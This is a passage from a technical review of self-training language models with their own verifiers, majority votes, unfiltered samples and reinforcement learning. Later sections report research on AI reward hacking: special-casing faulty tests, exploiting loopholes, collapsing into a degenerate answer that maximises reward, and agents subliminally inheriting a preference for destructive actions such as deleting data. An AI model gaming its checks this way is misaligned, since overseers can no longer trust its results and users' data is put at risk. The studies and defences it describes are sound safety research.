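On Natural Questions, a trivia collection, the gap was below one point for every model and often negative, although the largest models answered around 40% of the questions correctly. One would expect this from the data-processing inequality. The paper used only one-word verdicts here, so a better prompt might have revealed a small gap.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a more recent study, seems to disagree. It taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, through ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. So for a period, a model verifies facts better than it generates them.

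Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own wrong answers, filtering would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 87%:

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.87

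But the wrong scores in this test came from the researchers, not the model. A model's own wrong answer is the one it finds most plausible, and if it accepted those 80% of the time as well, the share would stay at 50%. *Mind the Gap* had models judge their own answers, as in self-training, so the two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training. Even a good filter would help only with games for which the model sometimes produces the right score.

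Their experiment on changed facts shows a more specific weakness of self-verifiers. After the researchers trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Nothing in training had indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A self-verifier would likewise keep approving outdated answers, and only a source outside the model could correct it.

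### Repeating the self-verified loop

*Mind the Gap* also ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. When the models gave reasoning with their yes/no verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With one-word verdicts, it disappeared after one round. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than their gap allowed, because some of their correct answers had scored zero before training for not being in the required format.

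Over these rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. To find the cause, the paper repeated the loop for the 7-billion-parameter model with two fixed verifiers.

| Verifier | Pass@k at large k |
|---|---|
| The current generator | falls |
| Qwen-1.5-72B, unchanged throughout | falls |
| Correct answers | does not fall |

The 72-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the loss, even though it is external, more capable than the generator and independent of the loop. On some questions it accepted a wrong answer, and the generator gave that answer more and more often until the correct one rarely appeared. In this experiment, variety depended more on the accuracy of the verdicts than on whether they came from another model.

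### Majority votes as the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key in reinforcement learning with a majority vote. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Solutions whose final answer matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The next step used votes from the updated model, so the verifier changed along with the generator.

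The researchers trained on three sets of competition problems and tested on three others. With two of the training sets, training on the vote reached about the same peak accuracy as training with correct answers, roughly double that of the starting model. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Longer training on MATH, one of the other two sets, led to a similar collapse.

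The early success is weaker evidence for voting than it looks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves when the rewards are random, so some of the improvement may not have come from the votes.

As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped towards its maximum and the model moved abruptly away from its starting point. It had begun writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. If all 32 solutions agree, they all earn the full reward.

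The ideal update rule doesn't predict this, because it would only lead the model to the most popular answer to each problem, which also earns the maximum reward and is often right. But a real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it can learn a shortcut that works for all of them at once. Training on a small set of problems may not favor such a shortcut. When Shafayat and colleagues trained directly on the 30 problems of one test, the model settled on one answer to each, accuracy stayed high, and learning stopped because nearly every vote was unanimous.

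They tried three remedies for the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Freezing the votes.** The starting model voted once on every problem, and its votes served as the answer key from then on. Training became stable and reached accuracy comparable to that with live votes.
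- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for at least three passes through the data. The vote could identify these problems without an answer key, by the size of the majority.

With frozen votes, a model that always gives the same answer no longer earns a reward on every problem, only on those where the vote happens to match. Keeping the votes independent of the training loop was enough to block this shortcut, but it could not correct errors in the original votes.

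### Better ways to ask the model for a verdict

*Self-Verified Distillation* uses a stricter self-verifier and a single round of filtered fine-tuning. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and each solution goes through three checks. In the first, the model guesses the question from the solution alone, and the guess is compared with the real question. The second check is for factual or logical errors, and the third is for whether the answer is correct. Each check runs five times, and a single negative verdict rejects the solution.

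The table shows the gain in accuracy, in points, averaged over two tests in each subject. The paper's abstract gives larger numbers for the 4-billion-parameter model because it adds the gains on the two tests.

| Qwen3 model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

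Two comparisons suggest that the filter caused much of this. In mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 4.9 points instead of 8.4 when the filter was a single prompt, also repeated five times, asking whether the solution was correct. Applying the three checks at test time, without retraining, raised the same model's scores on the two mathematics tests by 8.7 and 6.0 points, compared with 10.0 and 6.7 after training. The gain from checking alone is close to a direct measure of the generation-verification gap. Checking at test time can take up to 168 calls per problem, while the trained model needs one.

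The training data contained no reference answers, but the procedure did use some outside information. The paper used benchmarks with known answers to choose which checkpoint to keep, and it used the final tests to compare different numbers of samples and checks before settling on a recipe. These choices supply far less information than an answer key for tens of thousands of questions, but they protect the method from the kind of late collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

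The paper has no run with correct verdicts, so it can't show how much worse training works with a self-verifier than with an answer key. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on logic puzzles. Each person in a puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out which from their statements. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. They trained with DPO on preference pairs, so the models also learned from rejected answers.

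| Model | Before training | Self-judged | Self-judged, with revision | Judged by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion parameters | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With the simple self-verifier, the two larger models gained about 60% as much as they did with the answer key, and the smallest gained 13% as much. These figures are for the acceptance threshold, out of four tried, that gave the highest test accuracy. At the other three thresholds, self-judging made the smallest model worse.

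In the version with revision, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, then trains on pairs made of an answer it rejected and the revision it accepted. With the largest model, this nearly matched training with the answer key. The comparison favours the self-verifier, though, because the key was used only to check ordinary samples. Training on revised answers checked against the key might have worked better still.

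Further self-judged rounds raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%. A self-judged curriculum that moved on to puzzles with four or five people reached 44.8%, though it depends on someone knowing which puzzles are harder. Using the answer key only in the second stage raised accuracy to 53.3%, the same as using it in both stages. Using it only in the first stage gave at most 48.0%. In this one model, self-judged training on the easy puzzles prepared it for the harder ones as well as training with the key did, but self-judging could not replace the key on the harder puzzles.

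Qi and colleagues also report that pass@32 barely changed while pass@1 rose, which is consistent with the sharpening theory. Self-judging helped much less on open-ended questions from another collection, where many flawed arguments look plausible. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on a set of competition problems.

### Training the judge with an answer key

Another approach is to train the model to judge its own work better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had three Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems and then predict whether each solution was correct. The models were rewarded for correct predictions but not for solving the problems. They still became about as good at solving problems as copies trained only to solve them.

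| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per solution, trained to solve | Tokens per solution, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion parameters | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion parameters | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

A program compared every solution with a reference answer, and the result determined which of the model's verdicts earned a reward. The verifier was therefore an ordinary answer matcher, so despite the name, this is not self-verification in the sense of the earlier experiments. The study shows that a model can use an answer key to learn to judge solutions as well as to produce them.

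It also shows why a self-verifier may fall behind its generator. When the models judged solutions written by a different model, training on solving changed their accuracy as judges by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training on judging raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. A judge may therefore need separate training to keep up with the generator, and in this study that training required reference answers.

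### Gains from unfiltered samples

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) used no verifier in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They did not run the programs or compare them with reference solutions.

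The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent competition problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hard problems, its score rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and its pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%. Five other models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

If a model trained on exact samples from its own distribution, the update rule would leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' samples came from a different distribution. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they sampled at a temperature of 1.6 and limited each step to the model's 20 most likely tokens (top-k = 20), and among those to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens with at least 80% of the probability (top-p = 0.8).

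They explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the variable name that the rest of the line requires. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions, such as a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature prevents errors at locks but makes the model explore too little at forks. A high temperature has the opposite effect, so using one temperature for the whole program is a compromise.

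An example with their settings shows how training can ease this conflict. Suppose that at a lock, the model gives the right token a probability of 95% and spreads the rest evenly over 100 wrong tokens. Even at temperature 1.6, the cut-off removes all 100 wrong tokens, so a model that copied the samples exactly would always choose the right one. Now suppose that at a fork, the model gives three approaches probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

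| Stage | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Original model at its recommended settings, temperature 0.7 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Training samples, temperature 1.6 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Trained model at test time, temperature 0.9 | 62% | 38% | 0% |

The second approach rises from 27% to 38% of attempts, while the lock stays safe. This could explain why pass@5 rose more than pass@1 in all four Qwen models.

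In this example, the cut-off acts as a verifier for single tokens. It accepts only tokens to which the generator assigns a high enough probability. The method therefore filters tokens using only the generator's own probabilities and does not check whether the output is correct.

A stress test supports the view that the gain does not come from correct programs. Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 2.0 and removed the cut-off. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and many drifted into gibberish in several languages. The model trained on them still improved from 42.4% to 48.1%, provided that sampling at test time used a cut-off.

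Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better sampling settings could achieve the same thing without training. When they varied the original model's temperature, its accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, at best 11.8 points below the trained model's. For the three other Qwen models, the trained version kept an advantage of 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no decoding setting can reproduce the change.

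That conclusion is too strong. If the trained model reproduced the distribution of its samples exactly, the original model could produce the same outputs by applying the training settings at each token and then the test settings to the result. In the example, this two-step procedure also gives 62% and 38%. The sweep didn't test this possibility because it covered standard decoders, which apply temperature and the cut-offs only once. If a two-step decoder matched the trained model, that would show that the method only changes how the model samples. Any remaining gap would have to come from fine-tuning generalizing beyond the samples.

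Either way, the result contradicts the broad claim that training on unfiltered outputs can only harm a model, but not the narrower argument that a model needs an outside source to learn new facts or discover its confident mistakes. It also shows that a benchmark score can rise substantially without any judgement of correctness, which makes gains from self-verified training harder to interpret. A little outside information may have helped here too, because the researchers compared temperatures and checkpoints on LiveCodeBench v6 itself. However, the same model also gained 8.5 points on an older version with 374 problems.

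In contrast, *Self-Verified Distillation* found that training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered programs lowered its scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and that filtering turned the loss into a gain. Sampling temperature is a likely reason for the different results. That paper sampled at 0.8, which narrows the choice at forks, while Zhang and colleagues used 1.1 to 1.6 for their Qwen models. The two studies also used different model variants and training recipes, and neither tested the other's settings.

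Zhang and colleagues' results come from a single round. Under exact copying, a second round at the same settings would bring the two surviving approaches in the example to 57% and 43%, and the third would stay at zero. Further rounds would gradually even out the probabilities of the tokens the model keeps, even where the differences were justified, and could not restore anything the first cut-off removed.

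### Which kind of independence each comparison tests

Qi and colleagues compare a self-verifier with an answer key on logic puzzles, with other conditions equal, but this doesn't test the effect of giving the verifier independent information. Each puzzle determines its solution, so a perfect reasoner could derive the whole key from the prompt, and the key's advantage is that it makes no mistakes. Trivia is a better test of missing information, and on trivia the self-verifiers added almost nothing.

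Shafayat and colleagues' comparison of live and frozen votes isolates the effect of keeping the votes independent of the training loop. Both kinds of votes come from the same model and start with the same errors, so the difference in stability comes from letting the live votes change during training.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having a judge whose errors are independent of the generator's. When *Mind the Gap* replaced a model's own verdicts with those of a larger model, the new judge was both different and more capable. A cleaner experiment would compare a self-verifier with a different model that has the same true- and false-positive rates on the generator's outputs to each prompt. By the covariance formula, both judges would produce the same gain in the first ideal round. Any advantage of the different model would have to appear in later rounds, as the generator's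 mistakes shift towards the ones its judge accepts.

These experiments also don't test a model that has had no outside help with judging. Every self-verifier here learned to judge from pretraining on human text, which includes marked exercises, corrected proofs and reviewed code, and most had further training. A training loop that receives no outside input while it runs can therefore still depend on judgments people made long before it started.

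## What the verifier does not check

A verifier can judge one property of an output perfectly and check no others. Under the update rule, an ideal round doesn't select among accepted outputs, so their other traits carry over to the next model. As with single tokens, a trait that doesn't affect the pass rate keeps its share of all outputs, while one that is correlated with acceptance becomes more common. The table applies this to a verifier that checks only the final answer.

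| Output | Probability before | Verdict | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 40% | accept | 80% |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 10% | accept | 20% |
| Wrong answer, sound reasoning until a final slip | 5% | reject | 0% |
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | 45% | reject | 0% |

The share of solutions with flawed reasoning falls from 55% to 20%, because flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. But the share that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning doubles from 10% to 20%. These lucky solutions make up a fifth of the right answers both before and after the round.

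### Lucky answers

When answers are easier to guess, a larger share of the correct ones are lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues point out that random guessing gets 20% on the five-option questions of CommonsenseQA, and that simple word-similarity tricks get about 30%. Their model started at 36.6%. If it guessed at random whenever it had no sound argument, 43% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. If the questions had two options and the model had a sound argument equally often, the figure would be 66%. They name yes/no questions as a setting where STaR runs into trouble, and leave open how to filter out the bad reasoning there. In column-by-column addition, a mistake in the working nearly always made the sum wrong.

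Hints make the problem worse. Zelikman and colleagues left some hints in the training prompts so that the model could still use them, but it also learned that the hinted option is always right. When asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport and then answered "train station".

Training on solutions selected only by their final answers can still improve the model's reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after STaR and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the explanations. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. The ideal update rule does not change the relative probabilities of accepted solutions to the same question, so this improvement probably came from what the model learned on other questions.

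### Checking the steps as well as the answer

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) compared acceptance rules over five rounds on GSM8K, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and eight samples per problem. One rule kept a random solution to each problem, and another kept every solution with the right answer. The strictest rule added three checks on the reasoning: it recomputed the calculations that a parser could find, flagged quantities that changed value without explanation, and required counts to be non-negative whole numbers. The comparison also included a majority vote. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

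| Acceptance rule | Samples accepted in round 1 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 12.5% | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Majority answer | 80% | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Right answer | 78% | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Right answer and sound steps | 52% | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

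The step checks rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. The model's final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems it did not train on, was 51.2% with the step checks and 46.2% with the answer check.

In the loop that checked only answers, the share of right-answer solutions that failed the arithmetic check barely changed, from 15.9% in round 1 to 15.3% in round 5. With step checks it fell from 15.9% to 9.1%, and with no filter it rose from 16.5% to 21.2%. These measurements fit the update rule better than they fit Zhang's explanation for the plateau under the answer check, which is that flawed steps compound from round to round. The late dip from 86.6% to 85.8% is smaller than the one or two points by which repeated evaluations differed.

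The checks are looser than the term "verified reasoning" suggests. A solution passes the arithmetic check if at least 80% of its parsed calculations are correct, and a solution with no parseable calculations passes automatically. About 22% of the right-answer solutions in round 1 had no parseable calculations. Because these solutions pass more easily, they should have become more common under the update rule, but their share fell to 12% by round 5. Something other than the filter must have caused the decline. The comparison also used only one model and did not include a random subset of right-answer solutions the same size as the step-checked set. The five-point advantage is therefore encouraging, but it may not come entirely from sounder reasoning.

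Step checks of this kind also miss irrelevant steps, such as the one in the faulty bakery solution. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six kinds of flawed solution that still reach the right answer, all from a Qwen3-4B model trained on outcomes. In one kind, called miracle steps, the solution makes a crucial jump that human annotators could not follow. A program that only recomputes sums would not detect this jump.

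### A wrong rule that fits every training problem

Flawed reasoning can also survive because the training problems never expose it. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". They then ran a self-training loop in which the model wrote its own counting problems. Code written by the original model, without the misreading, supplied the answer key, which was almost always right on the problems that reached training.

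The loop corrected the misreading. In four runs, the share of correct answers on test questions where the misreading affects the answer rose from at most 5% to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. It reached 88% in the one run that continued to six rounds. But the accepted solutions were often unsound. Of the 840 that a program could parse, 11% listed a number above the limit and still reached the right count, and 29% began by stating the misreading.

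Suppose a model is asked how many numbers in the list 3, 7, 9, 12 are at most 9. The correct answer is 3, but a model that misreads "at most" as "less than" answers 2. A different wrong rule, which counts the numbers below the limit and then adds one for the next number in the list, gives 3, so the verifier accepts it. If the limit is 10, this rule gives 4, while the misreading gives the correct answer, 3.

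The models made this new mistake more often over time. In the six-round run, on lists that did not contain the limit, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 46%. The model's most likely answer was correct on 37 of 50 such questions before the loop and on 23 afterwards. A developer who tested only questions where the misreading gives a wrong answer would have seen nearly complete success.

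The training problems could hardly have distinguished the two rules, because only 4 of the 10,924 problems on this topic had a list without the limit. Chauhan and colleagues cannot say how much this gap contributed, compared with the unsound accepted solutions or the examples that introduced the misreading. They asked the model to write the missing cases, but it produced none in the 2,061 attempts they could check. It often changed the wording of the problem instead of the list.

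### Traits that leave no visible trace

A reader can find lucky reasoning in the text, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up traits from text that shows no sign of them. They named this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything but numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining outputs without the instruction, and it often names cats when asked for its favourite animal, even though the filter made no mistakes in what it checked.

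The usual explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters, θ₀. Suppose the teacher's parameters are θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is a small number. Let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y) at θ₀, which is the direction in which training on output y moves the student. The teacher's small change makes each output more or less likely by a factor of about 1 + ε g(y)·Δ, so outputs whose gradient points along Δ become slightly more common. Averaged over accepted outputs, the student's first step is therefore approximately proportional to

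(average of g over the student's own accepted outputs) + ε × C × Δ

where C is the covariance matrix of g among those outputs. The first term is ordinary filtered self-training. The second comes from the teacher, and because C is a covariance matrix, Δ·CΔ is never negative. No filter on the text can turn this second term against the trait, although the first term may outweigh it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supplies the last step of the argument. After an update δ, the student's squared distance from the teacher has changed by ‖δ‖² − 2ε δ·Δ (for Δ of length 1), so a small enough update with a positive component along Δ brings the student closer. If the student starts from unrelated parameters, the teacher is no longer a small step away and the argument fails.

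A self-training loop meets the condition automatically. When STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model, that model is the student, and the latest generator, which was trained from it, is the teacher. Restarting may therefore fail to remove a trait that the generator acquired in an earlier round. If training continues from the latest model instead, the trait is already in the parameters, and a filter that ignores it creates no pressure to remove it.

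In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters, using several versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students, in points |
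|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can occur without a shared start, but it is small. Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the original numbers. In another model family, OLMo, they acquired only 5% to 36% as much.

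The robustness of the effect is still disputed. Nief and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when they trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues found it with full training in the much smaller Pythia model. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student named wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, 20% under a different one and 13% under none, compared with 9% originally. These limits give a self-training loop little protection, since many loops use LoRA, including those of Zhang and of Chauhan and colleagues, and a loop usually keeps the same prompt format throughout.

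The analogy is also untested in other ways. In these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait and trained the student once. A generator in a loop would acquire traits as side effects, and these might be too weak to pass on. Its outputs must also solve problems, which could leave less room for a hidden signal than arbitrary numbers do. But the outputs are also longer and more varied, which could leave more room.

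### Sampling with one prompt and training with another

Developers often sample with a longer prompt than the one they train on. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows how this can undo the effect of a correct filter. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with their test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by special-casing its input, which counted as a hack. The sampling prompt encouraged such hacks, and 28% of the outputs were hacks.

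The researchers drew ten outputs per problem, kept only honest ones and checked the set by hand, which removed two or three hacks that a language-model judge had missed. They then deleted the encouragement to hack from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. Training on the same outputs with the encouragement left in the prompts made the model hack less.

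The update rule for this case differs from the ordinary one. If x is the training prompt and x⁺ the sampling prompt, the target of training is

p_new(y | x) = p(y | x⁺) V(x, y) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Since p(y | x⁺) has replaced p(y | x), the accepted outputs no longer keep their original proportions. Whatever the sampling prompt encourages becomes more common, as long as the verifier doesn't reject it. Here that was thinking about the tests. Half of the accepted solutions mentioned test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. If only 10% would have mentioned them under the plain prompt, training would push that habit from 10% towards 50%.

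A model that fit this target perfectly would still produce no hacks, because the training set contained none. The increase in hacks must come from imperfect learning, in which the model learns to think about the tests more readily than it learns to then answer honestly. The researchers agreed with a commenter that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable way to check this, but they did not do it.

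Subliminal learning could explain part of the result, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training, hacked less. In every model, deleting the encouragement led to more hacking than keeping it, so the visible reasoning matters even when a different model wrote the text. The evidence covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

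The same mismatch between sampling and training prompts occurs when STaR deletes its hints, and when developers rewrite repaired outputs as first attempts. A hint encourages the model to argue backwards from a known answer, and a repair prompt encourages it to rely on an error message. The accepted text may show traces of either.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to train on the prompt that produced the samples, which lowered hacking in the experiment above. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reverses the mismatch by requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompt, so that the model shows less of it when the request is absent.

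Combining different checks should catch more faults than repeating one check. In Zhang's first round, 84.1% of right-answer solutions passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% the consistency check and 91.8% the check on counts. If failures were independent, 67.3% would pass all three, and 66.3% did, so the checks reject different solutions. But a badly reasoned solution would probably fail several checks at once, so this pattern could also mean that many rejections are false alarms. Zhang's manual audit of 100 rejected solutions suggests that false alarms are rare, at 2% to 4%.

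Zhang also tried selecting directly among accepted solutions, by training a model to prefer step-checked ones over lucky ones. The model told the two apart in only 63% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and final accuracy barely changed (91.2% instead of 91.0%).

Auditing the accepted samples works when the fault leaves a trace. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) looks for that trace in the gradients a solution produces, as well as in its text. In one test, the prompts contained a loophole that let a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model pass without solving the mathematics problem. Fine-tuning on everything that passed left the model with a true accuracy of 5.7%, compared with 48.4% for training without the loophole. Removing suspicious solutions before fine-tuning recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

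Reading the text is a weak defence against traits that the text doesn't show. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the teacher was an agent that preferred destructive actions such as deleting data, and a keyword filter had already screened the students' training examples. A language-model auditor then caught all five planted test cases but removed only 1 of 1,200 real examples. Students trained after this audit chose destructive actions in 41.8% of trials, compared with 35.5% without the auditor. Results varied too much between runs to show that the auditor helped or hurt.

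The remaining option is to test the trained model for the trait itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recommends this whenever developers filter outputs with a reward model, on the grounds that such filtering changes unwanted tendencies as well as skills. In the paper's own test of an external reward model, reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by an average of 6.2 points, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Chauhan and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for testing, because the new mistake appeared only on questions that the original model had mostly answered correctly.

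## Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

Filtered fine-tuning discards every output that the verifier rejects, and it usually draws new samples only a few times per run. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that Rad and colleagues analysed, also trains on rejected outputs. It uses the same verdicts to give each output an advantage, which is its score relative to the others in its group (often eight outputs), and makes outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If one output in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failed output gets −0.38. If seven pass, each of them gets +0.38 and the failed one gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. GRPO then samples again from the updated model, and may do so hundreds of times in a run.

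It isn't obvious that failed samples should matter much. When samples are fresh, subtracting the group's average makes an update less noisy without changing its average direction. A small filtered step already follows the gradient of the pass rate, as the policy-gradient derivation showed. With fresh samples and small steps, then, the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. Any further difference must come from noise or from taking several steps on the same batch.

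### A fast start, then a slowdown

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) compares the methods on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Its filtered method, RAFT, draws four samples for each of 1,024 prompts, trains the latest model on the correct ones and repeats. A second version, RAFT++, adds two techniques from reinforcement learning. Importance sampling weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was generated, and clipping limits how far an update can push that ratio from 1. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, in percent. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected score.

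| Method | Trains on failed samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

With frequent resampling, filtering came within a point of GRPO on both models. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy had fallen much more quickly than GRPO's, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model no longer sampled enough different solutions. They tested this on the Llama model by raising the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability per update. Entropy stayed higher and the later results improved.

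Some of the early fall in entropy is harmless, because a model that improves faster also loses its wrong answers faster. Another part may come from RAFT++ continuing to train on problems the model has already mastered. Huang and colleagues' analysis suggests that training on problems for which every sample passes can lower entropy without improving the model. In GRPO, these problems add nothing to the policy gradient because all their advantages are zero.

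### What the failed samples contribute

Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's components to plain REINFORCE one at a time, again on the Llama model, to find out why GRPO performs better. Their REINFORCE scores a correct sample +1 and a failed one −1. If all four samples fail, the update lowers the probability of each, with no correct sample to reinforce.

- Dropping the prompts on which every sample failed gave the largest gain.
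- Dropping the prompts on which every sample passed did little by itself.
- Dropping both kinds kept entropy more stable. This version, Reinforce-Rej, reached 56.4% and 28.5% on the two models, level with GRPO.
- Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing.
- Subtracting the group's average, with no other change, did not raise the reward.

They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts on which every sample fails. The last result in the list doesn't fit that conclusion. Subtracting the average score also gives such prompts zero weight, since −1 − (−1) = 0, yet it didn't help. GRPO only adds division by the standard deviation, which seemed nearly useless in the other test, so something else must also contribute, perhaps an interaction between the components. The harm from all-failed prompts also depends on scoring failures as −1, because with a score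 of 0 those prompts have no effect, as in filtered fine-tuning.

According to Chaudhry's summary in *Is It RL or Data?* (2026), Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated the two signals more directly. Training only on correct samples raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k. Training only to make failed samples less likely often matched GRPO. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a wrong answer leaves more probability for other outputs, including correct solutions the model has rarely or never sampled.

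### Whether prompt selection explains the gap

GRPO learns nothing from prompts that are too easy or too hard, so its advantage might come only from training on better-chosen data. Chaudhry tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles in which the model must filter and transform a range of integers, then give the count, sum or median of the result. The experiment used two training methods on each of three sets of prompts: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, which are the ones GRPO could learn from at the start.

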